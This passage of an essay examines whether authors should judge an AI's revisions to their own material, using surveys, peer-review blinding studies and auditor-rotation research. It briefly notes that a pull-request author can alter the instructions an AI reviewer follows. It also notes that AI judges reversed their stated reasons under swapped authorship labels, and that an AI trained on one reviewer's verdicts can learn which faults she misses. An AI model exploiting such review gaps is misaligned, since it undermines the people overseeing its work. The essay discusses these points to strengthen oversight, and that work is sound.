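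Someone who submits a pull request can also change the standard by which the AI judges it. GitHub's reviewer reads a project's review instructions from the version that contains the proposed changes, and those changes can include edits to the instructions. GitHub presents this as a convenience, because a team can test new instructions before adopting them.

Reviewers seem to want more from AI-written changes than a second approval. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

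| Share of practitioners who | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| mainly rely on tests of the risky behaviour when approving | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| mainly rely on their own reasoning about critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| pause a review when ownership of the change is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

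Only about 13% of respondents chose a named maintenance owner as one of the most useful things to have before a review, regardless of who had written the code. For AI-written changes, they more often wanted a person to state that they understood the change and would look after it. This is a reason to keep authors involved even when they can't approve changes alone, because an outside reader needs someone to question. One respondent complained that with AI code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

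The survey respondents may be less strict in practice than they report. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of real projects in which many AI-written pull requests received no human review. They also describe an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work made no clear difference to how often the developers accepted it, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

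### The legal maxim, and a case against it

Lawyers have an old principle, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, that "no one should be a judge in their own cause". An early application is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. London's College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, and it was entitled to half of such fines. The judge Edward Coke held that the College could not be both a judge and a party. This ruling did not require him to find that the College had misjudged Bonham's abilities.

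The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the maxim is only half true. He considered impartiality one good among several, and thought designers of institutions often have reason to trade some of it for the others. The US Constitution departs from the maxim in many places. For instance, each chamber of Congress decides disputes over its own members' elections.

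Vermeule's argument is based on the difficulties and drawbacks of finding an impartial judge. The people with a stake in a question may also be the ones who understand it, which is one defence of government agencies that both bring cases and rule on them. A separate judge takes money and time. Handing a decision to outsiders also gives them power. If the president or the courts settled disputed elections to Congress, they could influence who sits in the body that is supposed to check them. Sometimes no impartial judge exists. American judges have had to rule on cases about judges' pay because every judge who could have heard them had the same interest.

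All of these reasons can apply to an author who judges revisions to her own work, though some apply more often than others. Husain's advice relies on expertise, which is a good reason to consult the author. But it justifies letting her decide alone only if nobody else could judge the change competently. Another hospital pharmacist could judge most changes to a dosing guideline, perhaps after asking why the original was written that way. The argument for letting the author decide alone is stronger for a program that one person wrote and nobody else has studied.

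Whether a second reviewer is worthwhile depends on the length of the revision and the harm an error could do. Having a second pharmacist spend an hour or so checking the 200 changes is worthwhile if it prevents one wrong dose. For a revision on the scale of Bun's million lines, neither a first nor a second human reader would be practical.

An outside judge is an improvement only if the outsider's own interests affect the decision less than the author's do. Suppose the hospital moved the decision from the pharmacist to a manager responsible for the drugs budget. The manager has no attachment to the old wording, but has an interest in cheaper drugs and could favour changes that recommend them. A textbook author might have similar fears about a publisher who wants a shorter book.

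Vermeule's argument is therefore a reason to compare the available judges before applying the maxim. It gives little support for letting authors judge revisions of their own work when a competent colleague with no stake is available for an hour.

### Do makers rate their own work too highly?

The rules are based on a worry that people judge their own work too kindly. Researchers have tested a closely related idea by comparing developers' studies of their own products with outsiders' studies of the same kinds of product.

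*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) examined nine tools that psychiatrists and prison services use to predict whether someone will reoffend. It covered 104 samples with a total of 30,165 people. The tools' designers helped write the studies behind 12 of the samples, and independent researchers produced the other 92.

They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*. To calculate it, one takes the odds that the tool flagged a person who went on to offend, and divides them by the odds that it flagged a person who did not:

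diagnostic odds ratio = (offenders flagged / offenders not flagged) / (non-offenders flagged / non-offenders not flagged)

A useless tool has an odds ratio of 1. The average was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent studies (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool flags half of the people who never reoffend, a ratio of 6.22 means it also flags about 86% of those who do, while a ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 75%.

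The main analysis counted people as flagged if the tool rated them a moderate or high risk. When Singh and colleagues counted only those rated high, they found no clear difference between designers and outsiders. Twelve samples is also a small number, and the two groups of studies covered different tools. The independent group included 21 samples for a checklist of psychopathic traits that its designers intended as a measure of personality, while the designers' group had none for it. Some of the gap could therefore reflect which tools each group studied.

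Earlier reviews had disagreed. One found a correlation between prediction and outcome of 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. Two others found no real difference, but both had ties to tool designers. The designers of two of the tools wrote one, and designers of well-known tools supervised the other, a master's thesis. Singh and colleagues criticise the methods on both sides.

Education research has a similar pattern. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of research on teaching programmes. Evaluations that the programmes' developers had carried out or paid for reported substantially larger effects than independent ones. *The dark side of education research*, St. Cloud State University's repost of news coverage of a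 2019 draft, says the developers' studies showed 70% more benefit to students. If an independent study found a gain of 10 points on a test, a developer's study would typically find about 17.

Several things could produce such gaps without any error of judgement, and they matter in different ways for an author-judge.

The simplest explanation is that failed trials go unreported. Rebecca Wolf, who led the education study, suspects that companies relabel a disappointing trial as a pilot and don't publish it. This explanation applies little to an author who judges revisions of her own material, because all her verdicts take effect, whether or not they flatter her.

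Developers may also choose favourable conditions. Kappan, an education magazine, mentions that they might leave out students who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests to measure success. An author-judge does something close to writing her own test when she sets the standard. For example, a pharmacist who thinks guidelines should be brief will judge her own brief guideline to be good.

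Or the product may work better when its makers use it. Designers know their risk tool well and may score people with it more carefully than others do, in which case their higher accuracy is real but other users won't achieve it. The same could happen with the guideline. If a sentence about reduced doses is ambiguous, the pharmacist reads it correctly because she knows what she meant, and sees no need for the AI's clarification, but a doctor on a night shift might misread it. Wolf's team found evidence against one version of this explanation. According to their abstract, reproduced in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia (2021), the programmes that developers evaluated were not simply more effective than the others.

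The remaining explanation is pride. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that some cases probably involved fraud, but that most developers believe in products they have worked hard on. This fits the finding that beginners valued their own paper cranes almost as highly as an expert's.

The two meta-analyses make it likely that makers evaluate their own products too favourably, perhaps by a wide margin. They can't show how much of the excess comes from biased judgement, because nobody assigned evaluators to products at random. They also don't test whether independent review helps. That would require comparing the decisions of journals, audit firms or software teams with and without an independent reviewer, and counting the errors that got through. Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, but it is often not done. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies in which a tool's designers or translators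 were among the authors, and none disclosed that conflict.

### How much of an author-judge's work is self-review?

An auditor whose firm kept a client's books is checking the firm's own entries, but the pharmacist is checking an AI's changes to a guideline she wrote. This is only partly self-review, and how much depends on the change.

If the AI adds a section on a drug that her guideline never covered, the expert has no earlier decision to defend. She is in much the same position as an outside referee, unless she told the AI what the section should recommend. If it updates a dose that was right when she wrote it, she has to give up her old text but doesn't have to admit a mistake. If it rewords a correct sentence, she is judging her own wording against the AI's, but patients should be no worse off whichever she picks.

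The risk from self-review is greatest when a change exposes an error in the original. Suppose the guideline has always given a maximum dose that is too high, and the AI proposes the right one. To accept the correction, the pharmacist must conclude that she was wrong, and perhaps that patients have received too much of the drug. ICAEW recognises a comparable situation, in which an accountant who discovers a significant error in a colleague's earlier work faces a self-interest threat, presumably because reporting it could harm the firm. The pharmacist would be discouraged from accepting the correction both by a reluctance to re-examine her own judgement and by a motive to leave the error alone.

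The expert would probably reject the change wrongly, which in this case leaves a dangerous dose in place after the AI has pointed it out. The hospital would record this only as another refused change.

Rules against self-review are much less relevant to the six faults she accepted, because the AI made those errors and she had no reputation to protect by letting them through. A second pharmacist might still catch some of them because, unlike the author, she would read the text without remembering what it used to say.

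A hospital could apply the auditors' approach only to changes that correct an error in the original, and leave the rest to the pharmacist who wrote it. But if she also sorts the changes, nobody else will see a correction unless she first recognises her own error, and the rule is meant to avoid relying on her for that judgement.

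## Does hiding who wrote each version help?

The pharmacist may not recognise that a change corrects her own error, or may not want to. A hospital could address this with a *blind comparison*, in which she picks the better of two versions of a passage without knowing who or what wrote either. If she can't tell that the old maximum dose is hers, she has no reason to defend it.

Blinding removes only the expert's reactions to who wrote each version. If she believes an outdated dose is correct, she will still pick the version with that dose when neither is labelled. If she fills in the missing words about kidney function from memory, she will do so no matter who deleted them. A mistake that she and the AI learned from the same old textbook will appear in both versions, so comparing them can't expose it. Blinding doesn't make a judge consistent either, as the refusals by METR's blinded maintainers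 showed.

In the guideline example, blinding would probably do little to help the pharmacist catch the 6 faults she accepted without noticing. It could lead her to accept some of the 9 sound changes she refused, if she refused them because they came from an AI or because they replaced her own words.

### What a label does to a judgement

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the effect of authorship labels using *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models read pairs of versions and chose the one that better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

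| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, towards whichever text had the human label. An author-judge would not normally see false labels, so the first two columns are closer to her situation. Adding a true label made people choose the AI's text less often, by 7.5 points, and the models by 19.6. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But a team that uses an AI as a judge clearly should remove the labels first.

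Labels may matter less to people when there is a rule to check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine. People chose that attempt in 12 of 31 cases when it was correctly labeled and in only 6 of 33 when it was labeled human, so the human label didn't help it. The models chose it in 11 of 38 cases with the correct label and 23 of 36 with the false one, and one model's output praised it for leaving out the letter. These groups are small, but if the human result holds for guidelines, blinding would help the pharmacist more with questions of wording than with a dose she can look up.

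Haverals and Martin also asked the models to explain their choices. When a model cited rule-following under both the true and the swapped labels, it used that argument to favour a different text in 30% of cases, although neither text had changed. For arguments about clarity, this happened in only 9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under the true labels and dismissed the same words as excessive under the swapped ones. The people in the study gave no explanations, so we don't know whether they do this too. The models' reversals are still a good reason to have judges write down their explanations before they learn the source.

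Some maintainers of open-source software reject changes just because they suspect an AI wrote them. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined 1,786 proposed changes that projects had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI output. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the change looked AI-made, and in another 54 the same reason came from a bot. In nine cases, the reason was a maintainer's opposition to AI contributions in general, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason.

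Nobody checked whether these changes were sound, so rejecting them may have been right. The sample also leaves out AI-written changes that nobody marked as slop, so it can't show how often maintainers reject a good change only because they suspect AI wrote it. Most of these maintainers were dealing with unsolicited work from strangers, whereas an author judging revisions to her own material has usually agreed to let an AI make them.

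Telling the judge the source can also be useful. If the pharmacist knows that this AI tends to drop conditions, she can check for missing ones in the version it wrote. An experiment by Hazra and colleagues, in which 297 people edited abstracts for an imaginary conference, provides weak support for this. Reviewers who did not know the source accepted 77.3% of the AI-written abstracts whose editors had known that an AI wrote them, and 70.6% of those whose editors had not. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = .081). The editors who knew changed fewer characters on average (211 against 245), so any benefit must have come from choosing their edits better.

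Editors who knew that a human had written the abstract they were editing changed 248 characters on average, compared with 310 for editors who didn't know. Those who knew seem to have deferred to the human author, though the acceptance rate was about 73% in both groups.

### Your own argument under someone else's name

None of the experiments on labels asked people to judge text they had written. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, came closer to hiding from people that the work they were judging was their own. They gave 237 people five short logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer.

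On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as another participant's. They also told participants that they had originally given a different answer, which was the correct one if they had been wrong and the most common wrong one if they had been right. A second experiment repeated this deception with 174 people.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
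| Said afterwards that they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among the rest | 56% | 58% |
| ... if their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| ... if their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

More than half of those who missed the trick rejected an argument they had written minutes earlier. That figure alone proves little, because they believed a different answer was theirs and may simply have stuck to it. But someone doing that would reject good and bad arguments equally often, and the participants rejected their bad arguments about 25 percentage points more often than their good ones.

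They had not been so discerning while writing the arguments. In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When those who didn't notice the trick later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, their share of correct answers rose from 43% to 64%. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the correct answer, because the researchers told everyone who had been wrong that they had given it. The pharmacist would have the same help if the AI's version contained the right dose.

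The results apply only to people who missed the trick, and they were not typical. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the people who missed it may not have been paying much attention. The arguments were also short answers to puzzles, and nobody's reputation depended on them.

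Even so, this is the best available evidence that blinding could help with the most dangerous wrong rejections, where an author rejects a correction to her own mistake. If the pharmacist thought a colleague had written her old maximum dose, she might more readily see that it is too high.

### What happens when journals hide the names

Journals and conferences have tested blinding on a much larger scale, although they hide a stranger's name from the reviewer rather than the reviewer's own. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the simplest experiment. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute, wrote a finance paper together. A journal sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. The main comparison covers 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author.

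Among reviewers who saw Inoua's name, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, so the name influenced their view of the content as well as their recommendation. Smith, a Nobel laureate, is an extreme case, and the experiment used a single paper, but every reviewer read the same text.

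Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied a more ordinary mixture of 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't, and used the blinded reviewers' scores to estimate its quality. Among papers of equal quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 when reviewers saw names. Coming from a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and coming from a top company by 2.10. A paper that otherwise had a 50% chance of a favourable score would rise to about 62%, 61% and 68% respectively. Some of the difference may come from which papers each group asked to review, because reviewers who saw names tended to ask for papers from well-known institutions.

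The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a trial with 3,739 submissions and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, reports that authors from richer and English-speaking countries did better when reviewers knew who they were, and that this advantage disappeared when the journal hid their names. Hiding names did not change how men fared relative to women. A writer at the research blog Absolutely Maybe is less confident that the evidence is strong and is unsure how large the effect was.

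Other studies mostly point the same way. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the conference began hiding names in 2018. This compares different years, so other changes could have contributed. A newer field experiment compared the fairness, reliability and validity of reviewing with and without authors' names. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) calls the result "complicated" and describes trade-offs.

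Reviewers also seem to become stricter when they don't know who the author is. Ucci and D'Antonio (2022), in *Double- vs single-blind peer review effect on acceptance rates*, combined randomised trials and found acceptance rates about 18% lower under blind review, though the trials differed widely. This could be a problem if the pharmacist judged one passage at a time, because she might reject more passages, whoever wrote them. It matters less when she compares two versions of a passage, since any extra strictness should apply to both.

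But blinded reviewers still disagree with one another. In Tomkins's experiment, the two blinded reviewers' quality scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 0.34 across 45 studies of peer review and notes that reviewers often miss major errors.

### What if the author recognises her own text?

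Hiding who wrote each version may help even if the pharmacist recognizes her own sentences. Journals have a milder version of this problem, and in Fox's study hiding names changed the outcomes even though just over half of the blinded reviewers had some idea who the authors were. About 60% knew or suspected, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right.

Leaks probably do weaken blinding, however. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compared ICLR papers that had received equal scores. Less prestigious authors had a disadvantage of 3.4 percentage points when an early public version had made the authors identifiable, and 0.2 points when none had. The pattern fits a leak of identities, though papers with and without a public version may differ in other ways.

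The pharmacist can be certain that a sentence is hers, unlike a reviewer who guesses a stranger's name. Because there are only two versions, once she recognises hers she also knows which is the AI's. About half of Trouche's participants said they had noticed their own argument after spending only minutes with it. Someone who wrote a guideline and uses it every day would surely recognise their own writing more often.

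A delay could help, as it did in Daneman and Stainton's proofreading experiment. It would suit a textbook author who finished a chapter a year ago better than the pharmacist, who keeps consulting her guideline. It also postpones corrections, so a delay of weeks is unsuitable for urgent errors such as a dangerous dose.

If the author sees only the changed passage, she has less to recognise, and she may not remember which of two routine sentences she wrote. But an excerpt has the same weakness as a change list, so she would still have to read the whole revision afterwards.

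A team should also make the two versions look alike. Struck-out words would reveal which version is older, so software can highlight the differences in both versions in the same colour. The expert can still see that "if kidney function is normal" appears in only one version, but the highlighting doesn't show whether it was added or removed. Fonts, spelling conventions and types of dash should match too. Someone has to check separately whether the AI damaged the formatting, because making the versions uniform would hide the damage.

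Giving both versions the same formatting doesn't disguise their content. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models only the titles and abstracts of new papers, with five experts in the field as possible authors for each. The models narrowed down the candidates more efficiently than people did, even without clues from style or references. The topics researchers choose and how they frame problems apparently help identify them. An AI judge may therefore work out the source of an unlabelled text, and a human author has many more clues when the text is her own. Rewriting both versions in a neutral style would hide more, but she would no longer be judging the sentences that will appear in the guideline, and the rewriting could add new faults.

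Another approach is to mix in changes written by people. If a colleague wrote a quarter of the changes, the pharmacist could no longer assume that every unfamiliar sentence came from the AI. This would reduce any prejudice for or against AI text, but not her attachment to her own words, since she would still know which version was hers. The colleague's changes would have to be the same kind as the AI's. If the colleague only corrected doses and the AI only reworded sentences, the pharmacist would soon be able to tell their changes apart.

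The most reliable solution is to have somebody else do the blind comparison. Unlike the author, a pharmacist from another hospital could judge the text without knowing who wrote it. She has no attachment to either version and probably can't tell which is older. But she lacks local knowledge, so she might prefer 250 mg without knowing that the author's hospital stocks only 200 mg tablets. The author could supply such facts in advance, on a sheet that doesn't mention the proposed changes. An outside reader can still favour fluent prose, as Röttger's readers did.

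### A procedure for a blind comparison

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for authors judging an AI's revisions. The experiments suggest one that a small team could run with a spreadsheet and a colleague's help:

1. The colleague, or a simple program, splits the revision into passages that make sense by themselves and keeps changes that depend on each other together.
2. For each passage, the program randomly decides whether the old version is A or B, stores the answer where the judge can't see it, and shuffles the order of the passages.
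3. The judge says whether A and B would lead a reader to do anything different, and if so, what.
4. She chooses A, B or "no difference", and writes a short reason.
5. She guesses which version is the original and says how sure she is.
6. After she has finished the whole set, the colleague reveals the sources. She may change a decision, but the first verdict and its reason stay on record.

The third step is there because choosing a preferred sentence doesn't check its meaning. In a blind comparison of style, the pharmacist could easily prefer a tidier sentence that has lost its condition. Asking what each version tells a doctor to do makes her more likely to notice the loss, which blinding alone doesn't help her see.

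The "no difference" option keeps her from inventing preferences. If she had to choose between two equally good sentences, her choices would add noise or reflect a slight liking for familiar words. The team can also use her "no difference" answers to identify changes that may not be worth making.

Her guesses about which version is the original show whether the blinding worked. If she identifies the original in 90% of pairs, most of the review was not blind. The team can look separately at the passages she didn't recognise, but these may not be typical, because she may best remember the passages she worked on hardest, which are also the ones she is most likely to defend.

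Revealing the sources at the end lets the expert use what she knows about the AI's habits, and the decisions she then reverses may show how much the source matters to her. Suppose she reverses 18 decisions, 15 of them in favour of her own version. If each reversal were equally likely to favour either version, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The reasons she gives may show whether she remembered a real weakness of the AI or just preferred to keep her own sentence.

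A team that wants to know whether the judge generally prefers one source needs a fairly large number of pairs. If she has no preference, she should choose the AI's version about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference *p*, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed is about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

This gives 194 pairs for a 60/40 preference, 47 for 70/30 and 783 for 55/45. Pairs she marks "no difference" don't count towards the total. If she marked 40 of the 200 changes to the guideline that way, the remaining 160 would give about a 72% chance of detecting a 60/40 preference.

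The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the AI replaced "administer" with "give" in 50 places, the pharmacist's 50 verdicts would mostly repeat a single opinion, so the team should count them as one. Even 194 independent pairs from one author would only show her preference about this kind of material, and researchers would need many authors to learn about authors in general.

Measuring the label's effect takes more work because the team has to compare blind verdicts with labelled ones. If the judge chose the AI's version 60% of the time without labels and 50% with them, the team would need about 388 pairs in each condition to have the same chance of detecting the difference. True labels had a smaller effect than this 10-point difference on people in Haverals and Martin's experiment, so one hospital revising one guideline probably couldn't measure it. The hospital can still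 hide the labels, which takes little effort once software has prepared the pairs.

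## Does changing the judge from time to time help?

An author who recognises her own sentences can't judge them blind, but someone else can judge some of the revisions. *Rotation* means replacing the judge on a schedule, or for a share of the items. Most simply, the pharmacist judges the AI's revisions for a fixed term, say a year, and then hands over to a colleague. A hospital with several qualified pharmacists could instead assign each batch of changes to one of them at random. Authors of related material can also swap some of their reviews. For example, the pharmacist could judge a quarter of the changes to a colleague's antibiotics guideline while the colleague judges a quarter of the changes to hers. A direct swap gives both of them a reason to be lenient, so if there are three or more authors, it is better to arrange the reviews in a circle, so that no two authors judge each other's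 material.

With rotation, each change has only one judge. If the pharmacist and her colleague each miss 30% of faults and split the 200 changes between them, about 6 of the 20 faults will still get through. The guideline becomes safer only if the new judge catches more faults than the old one, or if taking turns makes them both more careful.

Both are plausible. The colleague hasn't memorised the text and has no past decisions to defend, and the pharmacist may check more carefully if she knows that a successor will soon review her verdicts. But the colleague doesn't know the reasons behind the guideline and may apply a different standard. The best evidence on the net effect comes from auditors and inspectors, who judge other people's work rather than their own.

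### Auditors who have to hand over

The partner who leads a company's audit can get to know its managers well, and may become reluctant to question methods she approved in earlier years. Under US rules, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, though the audit firm can stay. Before 2003, the partner could serve for seven years and had to stay away for two.

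Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found that it does. They used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors have a client make before it publishes its accounts. Audit quality was higher in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. The improvement before the change fits the idea that partners take more care when a successor is about to see their work, and can't be explained by the newcomer's fresh eyes.

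Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found little benefit from rotating audit partners in the United States. Their data, from the US audit regulator, covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. Their measures of audit quality included accruals (the part of reported profit that isn't cash, which managers can most easily manipulate), the regulator's inspection findings, and restatements (corrections to published accounts). Almost none of these measures changed with the partner's years with the client. The study could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a client's total assets.

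Estimates are less certain for rarer events. The audit firms' own inspections found major problems in 8.8% of the audits they examined. The rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, or about three points between the first year and the fifth, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = .093).

The one clear exception was that companies announced more restatements in a new partner's first two years. But accounts from late in a partner's term were no more likely to need restating than accounts from early in it. So partners don't seem to have missed more errors as time went on, but a change of partner may have helped uncover old ones. If the same is true of guidelines, a new judge should reread what her predecessor accepted as well as judge the next batch. The pharmacist's 6 faults are already in the guideline, so her successor won't find them in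 a list of new changes.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. An adjustment is an error that the auditor caught, whereas published accounts also depend on the client's business and its own accountants. Adjustments are also an imperfect measure, since a client with worse draft accounts needs more of them. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to decline much, especially in a country where regulators, investors and lawsuits also keep auditors careful.

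The results also depend on statistical choices. In the simplest analysis by Gipper and colleagues, quality as measured by accruals appeared to improve with tenure, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for the client's risk, its business and its time with the audit firm. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, another US study, by Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), found lower reporting quality in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. That study assumed that partners left after exactly five years, but in the regulator's data 38% of the changes came earlier.

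Some of those early changes happened because the work was already bad. When a partner left early without an obvious reason such as retirement, the previous year's accounts were more likely to need restating. A hospital that replaces a judge after complaints, and then sees fewer faults, could easily wrongly credit rotation in general. Changing judges on a schedule set in advance avoids this mistake.

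US audit firms also worked more hours in a new partner's first year to keep quality steady, while their fees dropped at the handover. Hours later fell and fees recovered. At larger clients, the incoming partner seems to have started learning the job during the outgoing partner's last year, a practice called *shadowing*. Rotation may therefore have been harmless because of the extra hours, so a hospital shouldn't count on the same result if it gives a new judge only as much time as the old one had. It also shouldn't replace everyone at once, because changes of audit firm were more disruptive than changes of partner, and the regulator was more likely to find problems in a new firm's first audit.

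### Inspectors who return to the same site

Studies of inspectors more consistently favour a change. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Audit teams with at least one member who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5.

Factories fix problems between audits, so later audits should find fewer violations whoever carries them out. Short and colleagues allowed for this, and for lasting differences between factories. The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors got the easier factories. The researchers couldn't tell whether returning auditors noticed fewer violations or were more willing to overlook those they noticed.

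The effect is small. Each training course that the team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset it. Teams with more job experience also reported more violations, though the increase levelled off. Experience of the work and familiarity with the site therefore had opposite effects. A hospital looking for a new judge should prefer a senior pharmacist who doesn't know this guideline to a junior one who has used it every day.

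Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a larger difference in Florida restaurants. After allowing for some inspectors being stricter than others, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit. They think inspectors probably pay more attention the first time.

More violations don't necessarily mean a better inspection, because a newcomer might just list more trivial ones. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) looked at later product recalls, a measure that didn't depend on what the inspector chose to write down. It followed US medical device plants for seven years. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. The inspection results also became less reliable predictors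 of future recalls.

Only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits, so the 57% is much less certain than the 21%. Investigators might also have kept returning to plants already in trouble. However, a plant's recent recalls did not predict how many times the same investigator had been there, and the pattern held among routine inspections alone.

In the study's online appendix, recall risk was higher when the same investigator made consecutive visits and lower when an investigator returned after someone else's inspection, and the difference was large. A hospital might therefore not have to give up the pharmacist's knowledge permanently. She and a colleague could take turns judging the revisions.

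INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports the researchers' estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, which is cheap if inspectors' familiarity with a plant causes the extra recalls. But the estimate is based on past inspections, not a trial of rotation.

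Evidence from auditing is a reason to be careful about bringing back a former judge. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who returned to a former client after the compulsory break tended to treat it more favourably, judging by their audit opinions. Clients that had faced larger adjustments just before the break ended were also more likely to get their old partner back. A hospital should fix the order of judges beforehand, so that nobody can bring the author back because her replacement is too strict.

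Siemsen suggests that plants may relax their standards once managers know the investigator. A guideline can't do that, but an AI trained on the pharmacist's verdicts can learn which faults she lets through. The inspection studies may also understate the problem, because they compare a stranger with somebody who has visited once or twice, while the pharmacist has known her guideline since its first sentence. Replacing the author with another judge is probably a bigger change than any later replacement.

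### What the new judge doesn't know

A new judge has no stake in the original, which makes it easier to correct the author's errors but also to undo her best decisions. Suppose the guideline repeats the same kidney warning in six chapters, because the pharmacist knows that ward doctors open only the chapter they need. If the AI deleted five of the warnings as repetition, she would refuse the change at once, but a new judge could easily see it as an improvement.

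Frequent handovers can also make the text less consistent. One judge might approve "give" throughout the guideline and the next might let the AI change it back to "administer", so readers have to get used to new wording that is no better. If the approval rate falls after a handover, the AI may have got worse or the new judge may be stricter. Assigning changes to judges at random helps distinguish these explanations, because each judge gets a similar mixture. Suppose two pharmacists each judge 100 randomly assigned changes, and one approves 88 while the other approves 75. If they had the same standards, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time. Their standards almost certainly differ, though you can't tell from the approval rates whose are better.

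A written record of intent would prevent some of these mistakes. For each choice that a competent colleague might question, the author writes down what she decided, why, and what would change her mind. One entry might read: "200 mg, because we stock only 200 mg tablets. Reconsider if the supplier changes." The new judge can check that reason with the hospital's stores. If the entry were only "200 mg preferred", the judge would have to defer to the author, and there would be little point in having a new judge.

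The author should write the record before she sees the AI's proposals, or it may turn into a defence of her old text. She can't anticipate every question, so the hospital should add an entry whenever a new judge undoes something that turns out to have been deliberate. The record can also pass on her mistakes. If she recorded that a maximum dose comes from a particular trial, a busy successor may accept the dose without looking up the trial. The new judge can guard against this by judging each change before consulting the record, and by checking the reason behind any entry that would reverse her verdict.

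None of the audit or inspection studies tested a record like this, so we can only guess how useful it is. The new judge could gain the same knowledge by shadowing the author, but could also pick up her habits along with her reasons.

### Training on several people's verdicts

Rotation has another advantage if the hospital trains its AI on the verdicts. When the pharmacist judges alone and never notices a missing condition, a change that drops one earns the same reward as a sound change. Suppose a colleague who always notices missing conditions judges a randomly chosen half of the changes, and both judges accept every sound change. If an accepted change earns a reward of 1 and a rejected change earns 0, a change that drops a condition now earns 0.5 on average, while a sound change still earns 1.

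By Shapira and colleagues' formula for training, missing conditions become rarer relative to sound changes by a factor of

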